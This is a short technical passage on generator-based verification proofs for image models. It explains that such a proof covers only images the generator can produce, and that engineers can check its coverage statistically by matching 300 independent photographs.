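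Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, plus any error allowed around them. If the generator cannot produce wet roads or lens flare, the proof does not cover them. Engineers can test the proof's coverage on new photographs by searching for a generated image close to each one. If they find a match within the allowed error for all of 300 independent photographs, they have 95% confidence that at most about 1% of photographs taken under the same conditions lack such a match. They also need to check that the generator inputs that produce the matches lie within the range the proof covers.
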